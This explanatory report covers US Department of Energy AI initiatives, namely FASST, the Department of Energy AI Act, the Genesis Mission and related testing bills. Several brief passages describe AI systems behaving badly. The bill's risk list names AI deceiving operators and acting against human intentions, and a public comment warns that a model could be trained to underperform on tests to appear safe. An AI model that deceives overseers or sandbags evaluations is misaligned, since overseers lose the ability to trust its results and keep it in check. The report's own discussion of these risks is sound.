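In May 2024 DOE proposed Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), a programme to build its own frontier models for science, energy and national security. A Senate bill, the Department of Energy AI Act, would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for FASST and required DOE to evaluate the risks of AI systems. A committee removed the $2.4 billion in November 2024, and the bill expired with the 118th Congress in January 2025. Neither version of the bill reserved any money for evaluation. FASST was mainly a programme to build scientific AI rather than a safety programme, although DOE promised that the AI would be "safe, secure, and trustworthy".

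### The case for a government model

Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced FASST at an AI exhibition in Washington. He asked the audience to imagine a version of ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. Helena Fu, who ran DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, said FASST would work on problems that private companies would not or could not invest in.

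Later that month, Rick Stevens, a computer scientist at Argonne, made a fuller case to DOE's scientific computing advisers in *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology* (Stevens 2024). He argued that DOE needs the best scientific tools, that AI was becoming one of them, and that companies alone would not meet the needs of basic science and national security. He also argued that the government would need experts independent of the AI industry if it wanted to regulate that industry, and he thought DOE could be a "trusted neutral party". This last point is only partly convincing because, although the laboratories have no shareholders, a laboratory that was building its own frontier model with help from AI companies would have a stake in the rules.

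DOE published a roadmap on 16 July and said it aimed to build "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" with academic and industrial partners (Department of Energy, *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

### The four parts

The first part was AI-ready data. The laboratories produce huge amounts of data, but much of it is hard to train a model on. Detector readings, for example, are of little use without a record of the instrument and units. DOE planned to turn its classified and unclassified data into the world's largest high-quality collection for training scientific AI, and to share it with partners, according to its slides *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024). Divyansh Kaushik, then at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, warned in Axios that a model trained on classified data could give an adversary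 "a single point of attack". A spy might need to steal only one model instead of many separate files.

The second part was computing infrastructure. DOE wanted a new generation of energy-efficient AI supercomputers, with faster networks and more storage, and planned to develop them with the companies that make the hardware.

The third part was the models. Stevens listed 11, each for a broad field such as materials and chemistry, biological systems, the power grid or nuclear security. One of them, the "knowledge integration" model, would read the scientific literature, suggest hypotheses and manage the other ten. Argonne had already started work on AuroraGPT, a language model for science. Martin (2024) described a plan to train it on scientific papers and data, with a goal of one trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

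The fourth part was applications, such as better batteries, fusion energy, cancer drugs and work on the nuclear stockpile. DOE also wanted to connect the models to autonomous laboratories, where a model would propose an experiment, robots would run it, and the results would help train a better model.

The President requested $455 million for FASST, which Kaushik called a starting point, saying the program would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years. *FASST & Related AI Initiatives* (Hoisie, 2025), a presentation at Brookhaven, showed an earlier plan that divided $2.4 billion a year among the four parts in shares of $1 billion, $700 million, $500 million and $200 million, with no separate share for evaluation.

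### What DOE promised on safety

The third part's full name was "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI Models and Systems". DOE promised to develop, train and test scientific models, and expected this work to provide "insight into the properties of AI systems at scale". That insight would help it predict and manage emergent behaviours, which are abilities or habits that appear in large models without anyone training for them. Axios also reported that DOE wanted to study how models work and what makes them trustworthy.

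These were research aims, and DOE attached no list of tests, risk thresholds or deadlines to them. It also did not promise to test commercial models under FASST. That testing already had a separate basis. Fu's slides listed tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats under Executive Order 14110, on a different page from FASST. NNSA was red-teaming Claude before the announcement and could continue without FASST.

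Still, building a large model could have helped safety research. Few academics can afford to train one, and companies rarely let outsiders watch their training runs. A public laboratory with its own model could have saved copies throughout training, checked when a dangerous ability first appeared, and published at least some of the results. AuroraGPT suggests how this might have worked, since one of its eight working groups was responsible for evaluating skills, trustworthiness and safety. However, findings from a model trained mainly on scientific data might not apply to a commercial chatbot.

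### The Department of Energy AI Act

Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced S. 4664 on 10 July 2024, six days before DOE published its roadmap. Utility Dive reported that Manchin argued using the existing laboratories would be quicker and cheaper than starting from scratch.

The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) would have given DOE 180 days to set up FASST with the same four parts. The bill was more specific than DOE about safety. Within three years, DOE would have had to start research across the department on AI risks, reliability and alignment, which the bill defined as making AI systems "behave in line with human intentions". DOE would also have had to develop ways to release open scientific models responsibly and keep classified ones secure.

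DOE would have chosen national laboratories to host at least eight AI research centres. Each centre would have brought together laboratory staff, academics and companies to work towards a goal achievable within seven years.

A separate provision required a "comprehensive program to evaluate and mitigate safety and security risks" from AI. DOE had to consult the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence, and draw up a classification of risks. The original bill listed seven abilities that it had to cover:

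- generating information at a given classification level
- helping to generate nuclear weapons information
- helping to create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, infrastructure or energy-security threats
- helping to create malware and other serious cyber threats
- undermining public trust in AI or in national security
- deceiving a human operator or a computer system, or working against an operator's goals
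- acting autonomously in ways that conflict with human intentions

The last two go well beyond misuse of a model by criminals or foreign governments. They also overlap with testing that Commerce was to lead under its agreement with DOE.

The programme would have had little power over AI companies. The bill did not require a developer to supply a model or fix a fault, and it set no deadline for completing an evaluation. It would also have required DOE to report each programme's findings and spending to Congress every year, so legislators could at least have seen whether the department was neglecting evaluation.

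### Defining frontier AI

The bill defined frontier AI as "the leading edge of AI research that remains unexplored", including models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. The definition also covered any model with more than a trillion parameters.

The first half of this definition is hard to apply, because a model stops exceeding the best existing models once it becomes one of them. The second half is clear, but it measures size rather than capability or danger. Stevens put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters, so it would have counted. A huge but badly trained model would also have counted, while a smaller model with better training would not have counted on size alone, even if it were more capable and more dangerous. These flaws would have done limited damage, since the risk programme covered AI systems in general.

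The bill's definition of a foundation model closely followed that of a "dual-use foundation model" in Executive Order 14110, which Biden had used to identify models that might need oversight. To qualify, a model had to be good at tasks that pose "a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it was. The bill also told DOE to develop "best-in-class AI foundation models", so read literally, it told DOE to build dangerous models. This was probably a drafting mistake, but it shows how hard it is to use the same definitions for regulating AI and building it.

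### How the committee changed the bill

The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources approved an amended bill on 19 November 2024, according to AIP's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), and reported it to the full Senate two days later.

| | Introduced in July | Reported in November |
|---|---|---|
| Money for FASST | $2.4 billion a year for five years | No sum |
| Research centres | At least eight, with at least $30 million a year each | At least eight, with no minimum funding |
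| Workforce | At least 10% of the money, and 500 new researchers | 500 new researchers, with no share of the money |
| Risk programme | Seven listed risks | Nine listed risks |
| Money reserved for the risk programme | None | None |
| Definition of frontier AI | Over a trillion parameters, or beyond existing models | Unchanged |

The original version would have given eight centres a combined $240 million a year or more, and education and training at least another $240 million. That left about $1.9 billion a year for everything else, and DOE could have spent a large part of this on evaluation or almost none.

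The reported version slightly broadened the risk programme to cover hackers compromising an AI system's data and any other emerging risk that the Secretary of Energy identified. It also required at least one centre to focus on applied energy, and it removed the authorised funding for all of FASST.

An authorisation only allows Congress to provide money later in a separate appropriation, so the committee was not taking away funds that DOE already had. But the $2.4 billion would have given FASST's supporters a figure to cite when they asked for an appropriation. The committee sent the bill to the Senate without a written report, according to FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), so its reasons are unclear.

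The only funding clause left in the bill authorised "such sums as may be necessary" for a new system of reviewing laboratory visitors from countries such as China and Russia. This was a concern of the committee's senior Republican, John Barrasso, who spent most of an opening statement in September on Chinese spying at the laboratories.

Manchin's statement at that hearing, printed in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025), was mostly about competition with China. He cited a chart in which China had 37% of high-quality AI research papers and the United States 13%. Papers are a poor measure of who has the best models, and Stevens had told DOE's advisers that the United States was the clear leader in commercial AI. Manchin also said the bill would "verify the safety of new large language models".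 The bill only partly supports this claim, because DOE would have needed the developers' permission to test a model before its release. Manchin submitted a letter of support from AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron, which all make or design computer hardware and so could expect business from new supercomputers.

### What people asked DOE to do about safety

On 12 September, the day of the hearing, the Department of Energy (2024) published a request for public comments on FASST, with 16 questions. One was about what should inform the department's "ongoing AI red-teaming and safety tests", particularly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Two others were about the risks of releasing data and models openly.

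The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed four steps in its *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science* (Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero, 2024). DOE would first define the abilities that could lead to a pandemic. Before testing a model, it would set a measurable threshold for each ability and decide what to do if the model crossed it. It would then run repeatable tests before the model's release. Finally, it would apply the measures it had chosen, which might range from screening users to stopping the model's development. Setting the threshold in advance matters because a team that has spent a year on a model will be tempted to accept a bad result.

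Much of this advice concerned models that DOE itself might build. One of Stevens's 11 models would have covered synthetic biology, protein design and microbial engineering, and DOE planned to connect its models to robotic laboratories. Hanke and colleagues advised DOE not to use its resources for models likely to create pandemic-level risks unless a formal review found that the benefits outweighed the risks, and to keep the models private even then. They also wanted testers to consider what a model could do in combination with other models and automated laboratories, since two systems that are harmless alone might be dangerous together.

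They advised against checking dangerous designs in a real laboratory. Testers could instead see whether a model can make a harmless microbe spread more easily, which would indicate its skill without creating a threat. They also wanted DOE to keep the test questions secret, partly because a developer could train a model to do badly on them and so appear safe.

Mozilla (2024), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, wanted DOE to make its work public by default and to do red teaming with help from the open-source community. Mozilla argued that open systems are safer because many people can look for faults. This works well for ordinary software, where the maker can send out a correction, but less well for model weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Hanke and colleagues cited an open Llama 2 model that someone had modified to remove its safeguards, after which it was much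 more likely to give information on biological weapons. Volunteers without clearances also could not do the most sensitive nuclear tests.

The two sides disagreed mainly about a small amount of unclassified but dangerous data. Mozilla's proposal for open data covered only unclassified data, and Hanke and colleagues wanted DOE to share most biological data. They would have required researchers to apply for access only to data on how potential pandemic pathogens spread, cause disease, or evade immunity and treatments.

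In its *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024), the Center for AI Policy asked DOE to test for misuse and for technical failures that can occur without a malicious user. It also asked DOE to work with the AI Safety Institute and METR, an independent evaluator, and to use the test results to decide how much of a model to release.

Other respondents were more interested in what FASST could build. Public Knowledge's *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024) supported FASST as public infrastructure that would give the government its own expertise. The software industry association SIIA backed both FASST and the Senate bill, and asked for compatible data formats, better privacy protection and support for several cloud providers.

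### Was FASST a safety programme?

There is some evidence that safety was one of FASST's aims. DOE put safety in the title of one of the proposal's four parts, and the Senate bill included a risk programme that covered deception and loss of control as well as weapons. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood thought AI governance was the most compelling of the benefits DOE offered.

The evidence against this is stronger. DOE's stated aim was to build the most powerful scientific AI in the world, and its July announcement mentioned safety research only after supercomputers, batteries and fusion. None of Stevens's 11 models was for evaluating other models. Stevens complained that the government had been concentrating on "mitigating AI risks rather than exploiting advantage", and presented FASST as a way to correct this.

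FASST is better described as a programme for building AI that included some safety research. The bill gave safety more weight than DOE's own proposal did, but it reserved no money for evaluation, which would have had to compete for funding each year with supercomputers and eight research centres. Those had suppliers and host laboratories to lobby for them.

### Why it failed

FASST never received an appropriation. Lockwood noted in November 2024 that it had no schedule because it had no funding, and DOE still called it a "proposed initiative" in December.

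The bill also ran out of time. The committee approved it two weeks after the presidential election, about six weeks before the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. The full Senate did not vote on it, so it expired with that Congress, as all unpassed bills do. Manchin, its main sponsor, retired from the Senate on the same day.

The Department of Energy's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024) reopened the comment period until 17 February 2025 because of "overwhelming public interest". By then, the new Trump administration had been in office for four weeks. DOE does not appear to have published a response to the comments.

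Trump's victory probably ended FASST under that name, but the lack of funding was already a serious problem. NNSA's testing continued despite the proposal's failure, but DOE was left without a legal duty to evaluate AI risks. Such a duty would have been harder for a new President to revoke than an executive order.

### What survived

Hoisie gave the Brookhaven presentation on 23 January 2025, three days after Trump took office. He showed the four parts of FASST twice, first with their budgets and then with question marks instead. He then outlined a "FASST 2.0", which would help combat nuclear threats, develop deterrence technologies and achieve a "new era of US energy leadership".

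The new outline relied more on private companies. DOE's scientists would get first-class access to the leading AI models, and the laboratories would write a set of difficult scientific problems and test how well commercial models solved them. The tests would assess how useful the models were, not how dangerous, and DOE would use the results to decide where to invest its own money.

The first practical step was the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam in February 2025. The plan Hoisie presented was more rigorous than the event itself. The plan's main question was whether reasoning models would make the laboratories more productive. It called for data that would separate what a model had memorised from what it could work out, and both from the effect of a well-written prompt.

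The larger plan, to train scientific models on the laboratories' data and computers, returned in November 2025 as part of the Genesis Mission. Stevens was a key architect of that programme too, according to *Decoding the Genesis Mission*, the announcement of a talk. The announcement also mentions a Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, which was to build models of the kind Stevens had proposed for FASST. In December 2025 DOE asked for public comments again, this time on partnerships to develop such models, in its *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025).

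## The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a federal programme to speed up scientific research with AI, and DOE's national laboratories are at its centre. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, reviving FASST's plan to train scientific models on the laboratories' data. By October 2026 DOE counted 297 selected projects, and federal agencies had pledged more than $5 billion. The order sets strict rules on who may use the programme's data and computers, but none on testing how its AI behaves. Few of the projects seem to be about making AI safe or reliable, though the exact number is unclear.

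### What Trump ordered

Trump's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The government would use its scientific datasets to train foundation models (large models that scientists can adapt to many tasks) and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The DOE announcement *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) set the programme a target of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

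Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for DOE's part of the mission and put Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, in charge of it. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, leads the whole mission and coordinates the other agencies.

DOE's main task is to build the American Science and Security Platform, which has six parts:

- the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud services, for training and running large models
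- AI agents that explore possible designs, assess experimental results and automate routine work
- other computational tools, such as simulations and predictive models
- foundation models for particular scientific fields
- secure access to data, including government, public and company datasets and synthetic data from DOE's computers
- equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI can direct, such as robotic laboratories

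Much of this already existed at individual laboratories, and the new task is to connect it. A scientist could then find a dataset at one laboratory, train a model on a computer at a second, and send the model's suggestions to robots at a third. It is unclear how much of this works yet. In *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), DOE promised the teams it selects access to agent software, companies' AI models and the laboratories' supercomputers.

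### Which deadlines DOE met

Trump set seven deadlines, and there is public evidence about only three of them.

| Deadline | Task | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | Send Kratsios a list of at least 20 national challenges | DOE published 26 in February |
| 30 days after DOE sent the list | Kratsios reviews it and coordinates an expanded list with other agencies | Met in February or about five months late |
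| 22 February (90 days) | Identify available computers, storage and networks | Unclear |
| 24 March (120 days) | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add outside datasets | Unclear |
| 22 July (240 days) | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities | Unclear |
| 21 August (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on one challenge | Perhaps met in June |
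| 24 November (one year) | Report to the President | Unclear |

DOE released its 26 challenges on 12 February, according to Granted, a company that helps people find grants. The first deadline had passed, but it only required DOE to send the list to Kratsios, which DOE may have done on time. The February list may already have included other agencies' ideas. If it did not, the expanded list came on 22 July, when the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) named 18 challenges for agencies across the government.

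The August deadline matters most because it concerns whether the platform works. DOE does not appear to have announced that it met the deadline, and Trump only told it to "seek to" do so. In June, NNSA announced a test vehicle called Aires Tide and described it as "the first tangible demonstration of the platform", which would mean DOE finished two months early if that counts. Aires Tide shows that the weapons laboratories can combine AI, supercomputers and 3D printing in one project, but not that a scientist elsewhere can log in and use a shared system.

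The annual report goes to the President, and DOE has no duty to publish it.

### How the closed loop works

Gil described the plan as linking facilities, data and computing "into one closed-loop system". This is the cycle FASST had planned, in which a model proposes an experiment, robots run it, and the model learns from the results.

Lawrence Berkeley's *Genesis Mission Projects*, for example, describes a planned team of AI agents that will propose, test and refine ideas about new materials in the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory. The agents will draw on scientific papers, simulations and earlier experiments.

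Suppose the goal is a better battery material. One AI agent suggests a compound and a recipe for making it. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them in a furnace, and measure what comes out. If only half the powder has turned into the compound, another agent compares this with the prediction and suggests a higher temperature. The result also goes into the training data for the next version of the model, which should then make better predictions about similar compounds. Failed experiments are valuable here because scientists rarely publish them, so models are trained on few of them.

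Berkeley Lab hopes the system could make reasoning and discovery 100 times faster. The project has barely begun, and that speedup would be hard to achieve by automation alone, because a robot can't make a furnace heat a powder any faster. If heating and measuring take a tenth of a research cycle, doing everything else instantly would make the cycle at most ten times faster. The rest of the speedup would have to come from needing fewer cycles, which depends on how good the model's suggestions are.

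The loop can also reinforce its own mistakes. If the software misreads a measurement and records a failed recipe as a success, the model learns from the false result and proposes similar recipes. A scientist who checked every result would probably notice the error, but would also slow the loop down. In chemistry or biology, a bad suggestion could be dangerous as well as wasteful, because a robot may carry it out before anyone has looked at it.

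### Security rules without safety rules

Trump ordered DOE to apply "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" to everyone who wants to use the platform. The platform must meet federal rules on classified information, cybersecurity and supply chain security. Outside collaborators face "uniform and stringent" controls on data, and must obey privacy law and export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries.

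All of these rules protect the programme from people such as spies, thieves and hackers. The order contains no rules on the safety of the AI itself, and the word "safety" does not appear in it. Such rules might require DOE to test whether a model gives dangerous help to an authorised user, whether an agent keeps to its instructions, or whether a robotic laboratory stops when something goes wrong. The order's "Evaluation and Reporting" section covers the programme's progress, including the state of the platform and the number of users, publications and commercial products.

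The difference could matter in practice. For example, a biologist who has passed every background check might ask an approved agent to make a microbe grow faster. The agent might find a genetic change that works but also makes the microbe resistant to antibiotics, even though nobody broke a security rule or leaked a secret.

The nearest thing to a safety provision is the review of robotic laboratories, which required DOE to consider the "technical and operational standards needed". These standards could include rules for stopping an experiment or deciding which experiments need human approval, but it is unclear whether DOE considered such rules.

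The omission may matter less than it seems, because the laboratories already have rules for handling chemicals, pathogens and radioactive material, which the order did not suspend, and DOE can add safety tests on its own initiative. But the existing rules are mostly designed for experiments planned by a person who understands the hazards. In 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security advised DOE to set danger thresholds before testing biological models, and to consider what a model could do when connected to an automated laboratory. Trump made biotechnology one of the mission's six priority fields but did not ask for either step.

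### What the $5 billion counts

The $5 billion combines pledges from many agencies, and less than a tenth of it pays for the projects DOE has chosen.

The White House announced the $5 billion total on 22 July 2026 and described it as federal commitments from more than 15 agencies, which would contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. It is unclear whether the total includes the value of the datasets and facilities. If it does, some of the $5 billion reflects assets the government already owned.

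AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, gives the amounts that some agencies announced:

| Agency | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DOE | Over $250 million | The first research awards |
| Department of Defense | Over $200 million | Fiscal year 2026 |
| Department of Defense | Over $1.3 billion | Fiscal year 2027 |
| NASA | Over $100 million | An estimate for "the next few years" |

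These add up to about $1.85 billion, which leaves more than $3 billion that agencies have not publicly broken down. The largest item was also uncertain, because Congress had not yet passed the 2027 spending bills when the Department of Defense made its pledge.

Companies and other partners also promised at least $800 million. This is probably separate from the $5 billion, which the White House described as federal money.

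The large total has caused some confusion about the 278 projects DOE chose in July, which will share far less than the maximum of $5 billion that Skinner reported for the innovation policy organisation SSTI. AIP reported that the largest project's $60 million was about a fifth of the money for all 278, which implies a total of roughly $300 million. This fits the $293 million that DOE had offered in its call for applications, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. The other 277 projects average less than $900,000 each.

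Genesis also has some earlier funding. It had no defined budget when Trump announced it, Scientific American noted, but Congress had separately provided $150 million for scientific AI models and $115 million for AI at NNSA, according to Granted. Argonne leads the consortium building the models, with $30 million.

### From 278 projects to 297

DOE received more than 5,000 applications, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). Fewer than 6% succeeded. Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. Sixteen of the 17 national laboratories take part. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects between them, on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026).

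Phase I of the programme funds small trials of an idea, and Phase II funds larger projects. All the July projects except Prometheus seem to be in Phase I. Idaho National Laboratory leads Prometheus, and Penn State, one of the partners, describes it as the first Phase II award. Prometheus is almost certainly the $60 million project to use AI to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply.

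On 8 October DOE announced another 12 Phase II projects, worth $159 million in total, and six more in Phase I. The larger ones include a simulated copy of a fusion machine at Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a database of RNA structures at the University of California San Diego, and software at Lawrence Berkeley for designing and running particle accelerators. DOE then put its first-year total at 297 in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The announced figures add up to one fewer:

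| | Phase I | Phase II | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 277 | 1 | 278 |
| October | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Sum | 283 | 13 | 296 |
| DOE's stated total | | | 297 |

DOE does not appear to have explained the difference. It may have added a project between the two announcements, or counted Prometheus separately from the 278, although in July it listed that $60 million project among them. The true number could also be lower, because the July selections were only invitations to negotiate an award, and DOE kept the right to cancel any of them.

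The July projects had already used roughly all of the $293 million, so the October money was probably additional. That would bring DOE's awards for the year to between $410 million and $460 million.

### How many projects are about safety

Nobody can reliably count the safety projects without reading all 297 project descriptions, because titles often don't show what a team will do. University announcements identify at least one project with safety as a main subject. *UTA selected for landmark DOE AI initiative* (UT Arlington, 2026) describes a University of Texas at Arlington project to keep scientific AI "trustworthy, resilient and secure". *Department of Energy selects 5 U of A research projects* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes a University of Arizona project on trustworthy AI, but this may be the same one. The known minimum is therefore one or two of the 297 projects, or less than 1%.

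The true share is probably higher than that, but still small. Lawrence Berkeley describes 13 projects that it leads, and none is mainly about evaluating AI, making it reliable, understanding how it works or keeping robotic laboratories safe. The closest is HERALD, a security project that will use AI to search old nuclear documents for sensitive details before the government releases them. At least nine of the 12 Phase II projects from October are about building scientific tools rather than safety. Finding no safety projects among these 22 is only weak evidence that the share is small, since they are not a random sample. If one Genesis project in 20 were about safety, even a random sample of 22 would contain none about a third of the time.

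According to UT Arlington, all Phase I teams must rigorously test whether their AI speeds up discovery, improves predictions or leads to new insights. A team could pass all these tests of usefulness without learning what its agent does when an instrument fails or a user gives it a dangerous instruction.

DOE is funding more safety work through a separate call for robotics projects. In October it chose four testbeds, with $30 million over three years between them, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026). The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026) describes two that will do a lot of testing:

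- DART, at Brookhaven, will study when scientists can rely on a robot working by itself. The team will build simulations designed to make robots fail and compile an atlas of confirmed failures. It will also check whether the experiment came out right, as well as whether the robot made the correct movements. A robot can pour a liquid perfectly into the wrong tube.
- TRACE, at Oak Ridge, will connect robots, instruments and AI agents from different laboratories. It includes safety tests, complete records of what each system did, and evaluations that other teams can repeat.

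The other two testbeds, at Argonne and the SLAC laboratory in California, mainly aim to make robots more capable, though Argonne's includes safety mechanisms. Adding all four to the 297 gives three or four known safety projects out of 301, or about 1%. These projects are useful, and DART in particular could catch the kind of error that a closed loop would otherwise learn from. But they deal with accidents and unreliable results, and neither DART nor TRACE addresses whether a scientific model could help someone make a weapon.

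### AI companies and NIST

Gil told Congress in December 2025 that the mission needed a "spirit of partnership" with the private sector, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026). DOE organises this partnership through the Genesis Mission Consortium. In July 2026 the consortium included all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropies, according to the Department of Energy (2026). DOE then opened it to universities.

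The partners' $800 million includes computing credits, access to AI models, cloud services, expertise and some direct funding. DOE has not given a breakdown. AIP reported one contribution, $40 million from Google in cloud credits and AI tokens (the units of text that companies charge for). The credits and tokens probably cost Google less than their list price, and they may create future customers. A team that uses them to build agents around Google's models will have to pay for the models or rebuild the agents when the credits run out.

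The weapons laboratories were already using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models when Genesis began. It is unclear whether Anthropic is still a partner in the mission after Trump's February 2026 order.

Trump told DOE to write standard agreements for sharing data and models, and clear policies on who owns discoveries. Ownership is hard to decide in a closed loop. If a company's model is trained further on government data and designs a valuable alloy, which a university's robot then makes, the company, the government and the university all have some claim to it. It is unclear what DOE has decided, or whether any of the agreements lets the laboratories test the companies' models for dangerous abilities.

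In August 2026 NIST, which is the home of CAISSI and has experience of such tests, became a partner in the mission by signing a memorandum of understanding with DOE's Office of Science. But the two agencies agreed to work on subjects such as biotechnology, quantum science and materials. NIST will contribute two projects it runs with the non-profit MITRE. One will use AI to increase drone production tenfold in two years, and the other will build agents that detect and repair cyberattacks on power grids, water plants and other critical infrastructure.

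NIST did not mention model testing in its announcement, though it said the agencies were discussing further areas of work. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after only three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had taken over temporarily, according to AIP. The new agreement did not have to cover testing because the 2024 agreement between DOE and Commerce already does. Still, the new agreement was a natural opportunity to have the centre examine the mission's own models, and neither agency announced a plan to do so.

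### Aires Tide

Aires Tide is an experimental vehicle that engineers drop from the air to collect data. NNSA (2026) announced it in June as a product of the Genesis Mission. The three weapons laboratories developed it with NNSA's manufacturing site in Kansas City, using AI, 3D printing and two supercomputers, Venado and Livermore's El Capitan. In May they dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over an Army test site in Utah, and NNSA called both tests successful.

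NNSA says the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing, but it did not publish the cost or timetable, or identify the older vehicle it used for comparison. It also did not separate the effect of AI from that of 3D printing, which can save a lot of time and money on its own. To measure what AI added, NNSA would have to compare Aires Tide with a similar printed vehicle that engineers had designed without AI. OpenAI's o3 was available on Venado, but it is unclear whether the designers used it.

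NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, said that the new approach kept "human judgment firmly at the center". That judgment will be important if NNSA uses the approach for weapons. One of the White House's 18 challenges is to use AI agents to shorten the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components. Engineers can drop a vehicle like Aires Tide to see whether it works, but they cannot test a complete nuclear weapon that way without explosive nuclear tests. An agent's mistake could go undetected in every simulation if the simulations shared the same wrong assumption. Two successful drop tests are therefore only limited evidence that the method is safe for the rest of NNSA's work.

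### The change to "Super Intelligence"

In July 2026 DOE still described Genesis as an artificial intelligence programme. On 29 September Trump ordered agencies to change the term, and by 8 October DOE was announcing awards for "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". DOE's *The Genesis Mission Platform* now calls the platform an "SI-driven discovery system".

The new name refers to the same technology. DOE uses "superintelligence" for any AI, while AI researchers usually use it for a system far better than any human at almost everything. One of the October projects has "Multi-agent AI Expert" in its title, and DOE describes it as an SI platform for managing underground reservoirs. This usage makes official documents harder to interpret. If DOE wrote rules for superintelligence, readers would have to ask whether the rules covered any AI or only extraordinarily powerful systems.

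### Arguments for the programme and against its design

The main argument for Genesis is that the government already has the resources for better science but keeps them in separate places. Gil expects the mission to become "a scientific instrument for the ages". Kratsios called it the "crown jewel of American AI for science" in testimony published by the House Science Committee (2026), and says it will use AI for discovery "at a scale no one else on the planet can match".

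Some of the planned combinations support this argument. The Department of Veterans Affairs has health records and genetic data from very many people, and DOE has the computers to train models on them. NASA and DOE plan to search more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft. No company has all of these datasets, and few would pay to analyse old telescope images. The 5,000 applications also suggest that scientists want the programme, although researchers who lack other funding will apply for whatever is available.

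Cuts and delays to other science funding are a serious weakness in the plan. Scientific American reported that members of Congress questioned Kratsios about major cuts to National Science Foundation grants and nearly $1 billion in grants that the administration had held up. AI can help scientists analyse data faster, but people still have to collect the data and train new scientists. If the cuts reduce that work, Genesis could make individual projects more productive while American science as a whole produces less.

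The timetable is another problem because it favours teams with an impressive example over teams that have looked hard for failures. Teams that DOE chose on 22 July have until 17 December to apply for the larger Phase II awards, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026). That is less than five months, and they had to negotiate their awards before starting. Teams can produce a quick demonstration in that time, but a careful study of how often the AI is wrong usually takes longer. DOE could correct this bias by asking every Phase II applicant to report its system's errors and by crediting good reports in the competition.

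Connecting so many laboratories also increases the damage that one intruder or one faulty agent could do. Critics of FASST had warned that a model trained on classified data would be a single point of attack, and the same applies to a platform that can reach data, computers and robots at many sites. The order's vetting and cybersecurity rules address intruders, but they would do less to stop an authorised agent from sending the same bad instruction to several laboratories.

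Finally, it will be hard to tell whether the programme achieves its goal of doubling productivity in ten years (about 7% a year), because there is no agreed way to measure the productivity of science. Trump asked DOE to report on "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies". Publications are a particularly poor measure for this programme, because AI makes it easy to write more papers without discovering more. In October 2026 DOE started a metascience initiative (research on how science works) to support the goal. A sensible first task would be to estimate how productive the laboratories were before Genesis, because DOE needs that baseline to show that productivity has doubled.

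## Bills that would make laboratory testing compulsory

Two bills in the 119th Congress would require AI developers to take part in DOE testing, which is now voluntary. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. It covers a wide range of risks and sets fines of at least $1 million a day. Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs introduced the ATOMIC Act (H.R. 9965), which covers only nuclear risks, in July 2026. Even S. 2938, the stricter bill, would allow a company to release a model that had done badly in DOE's tests. Neither bill appears to have left committee, and both will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027.

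### Which models S. 2938 covers

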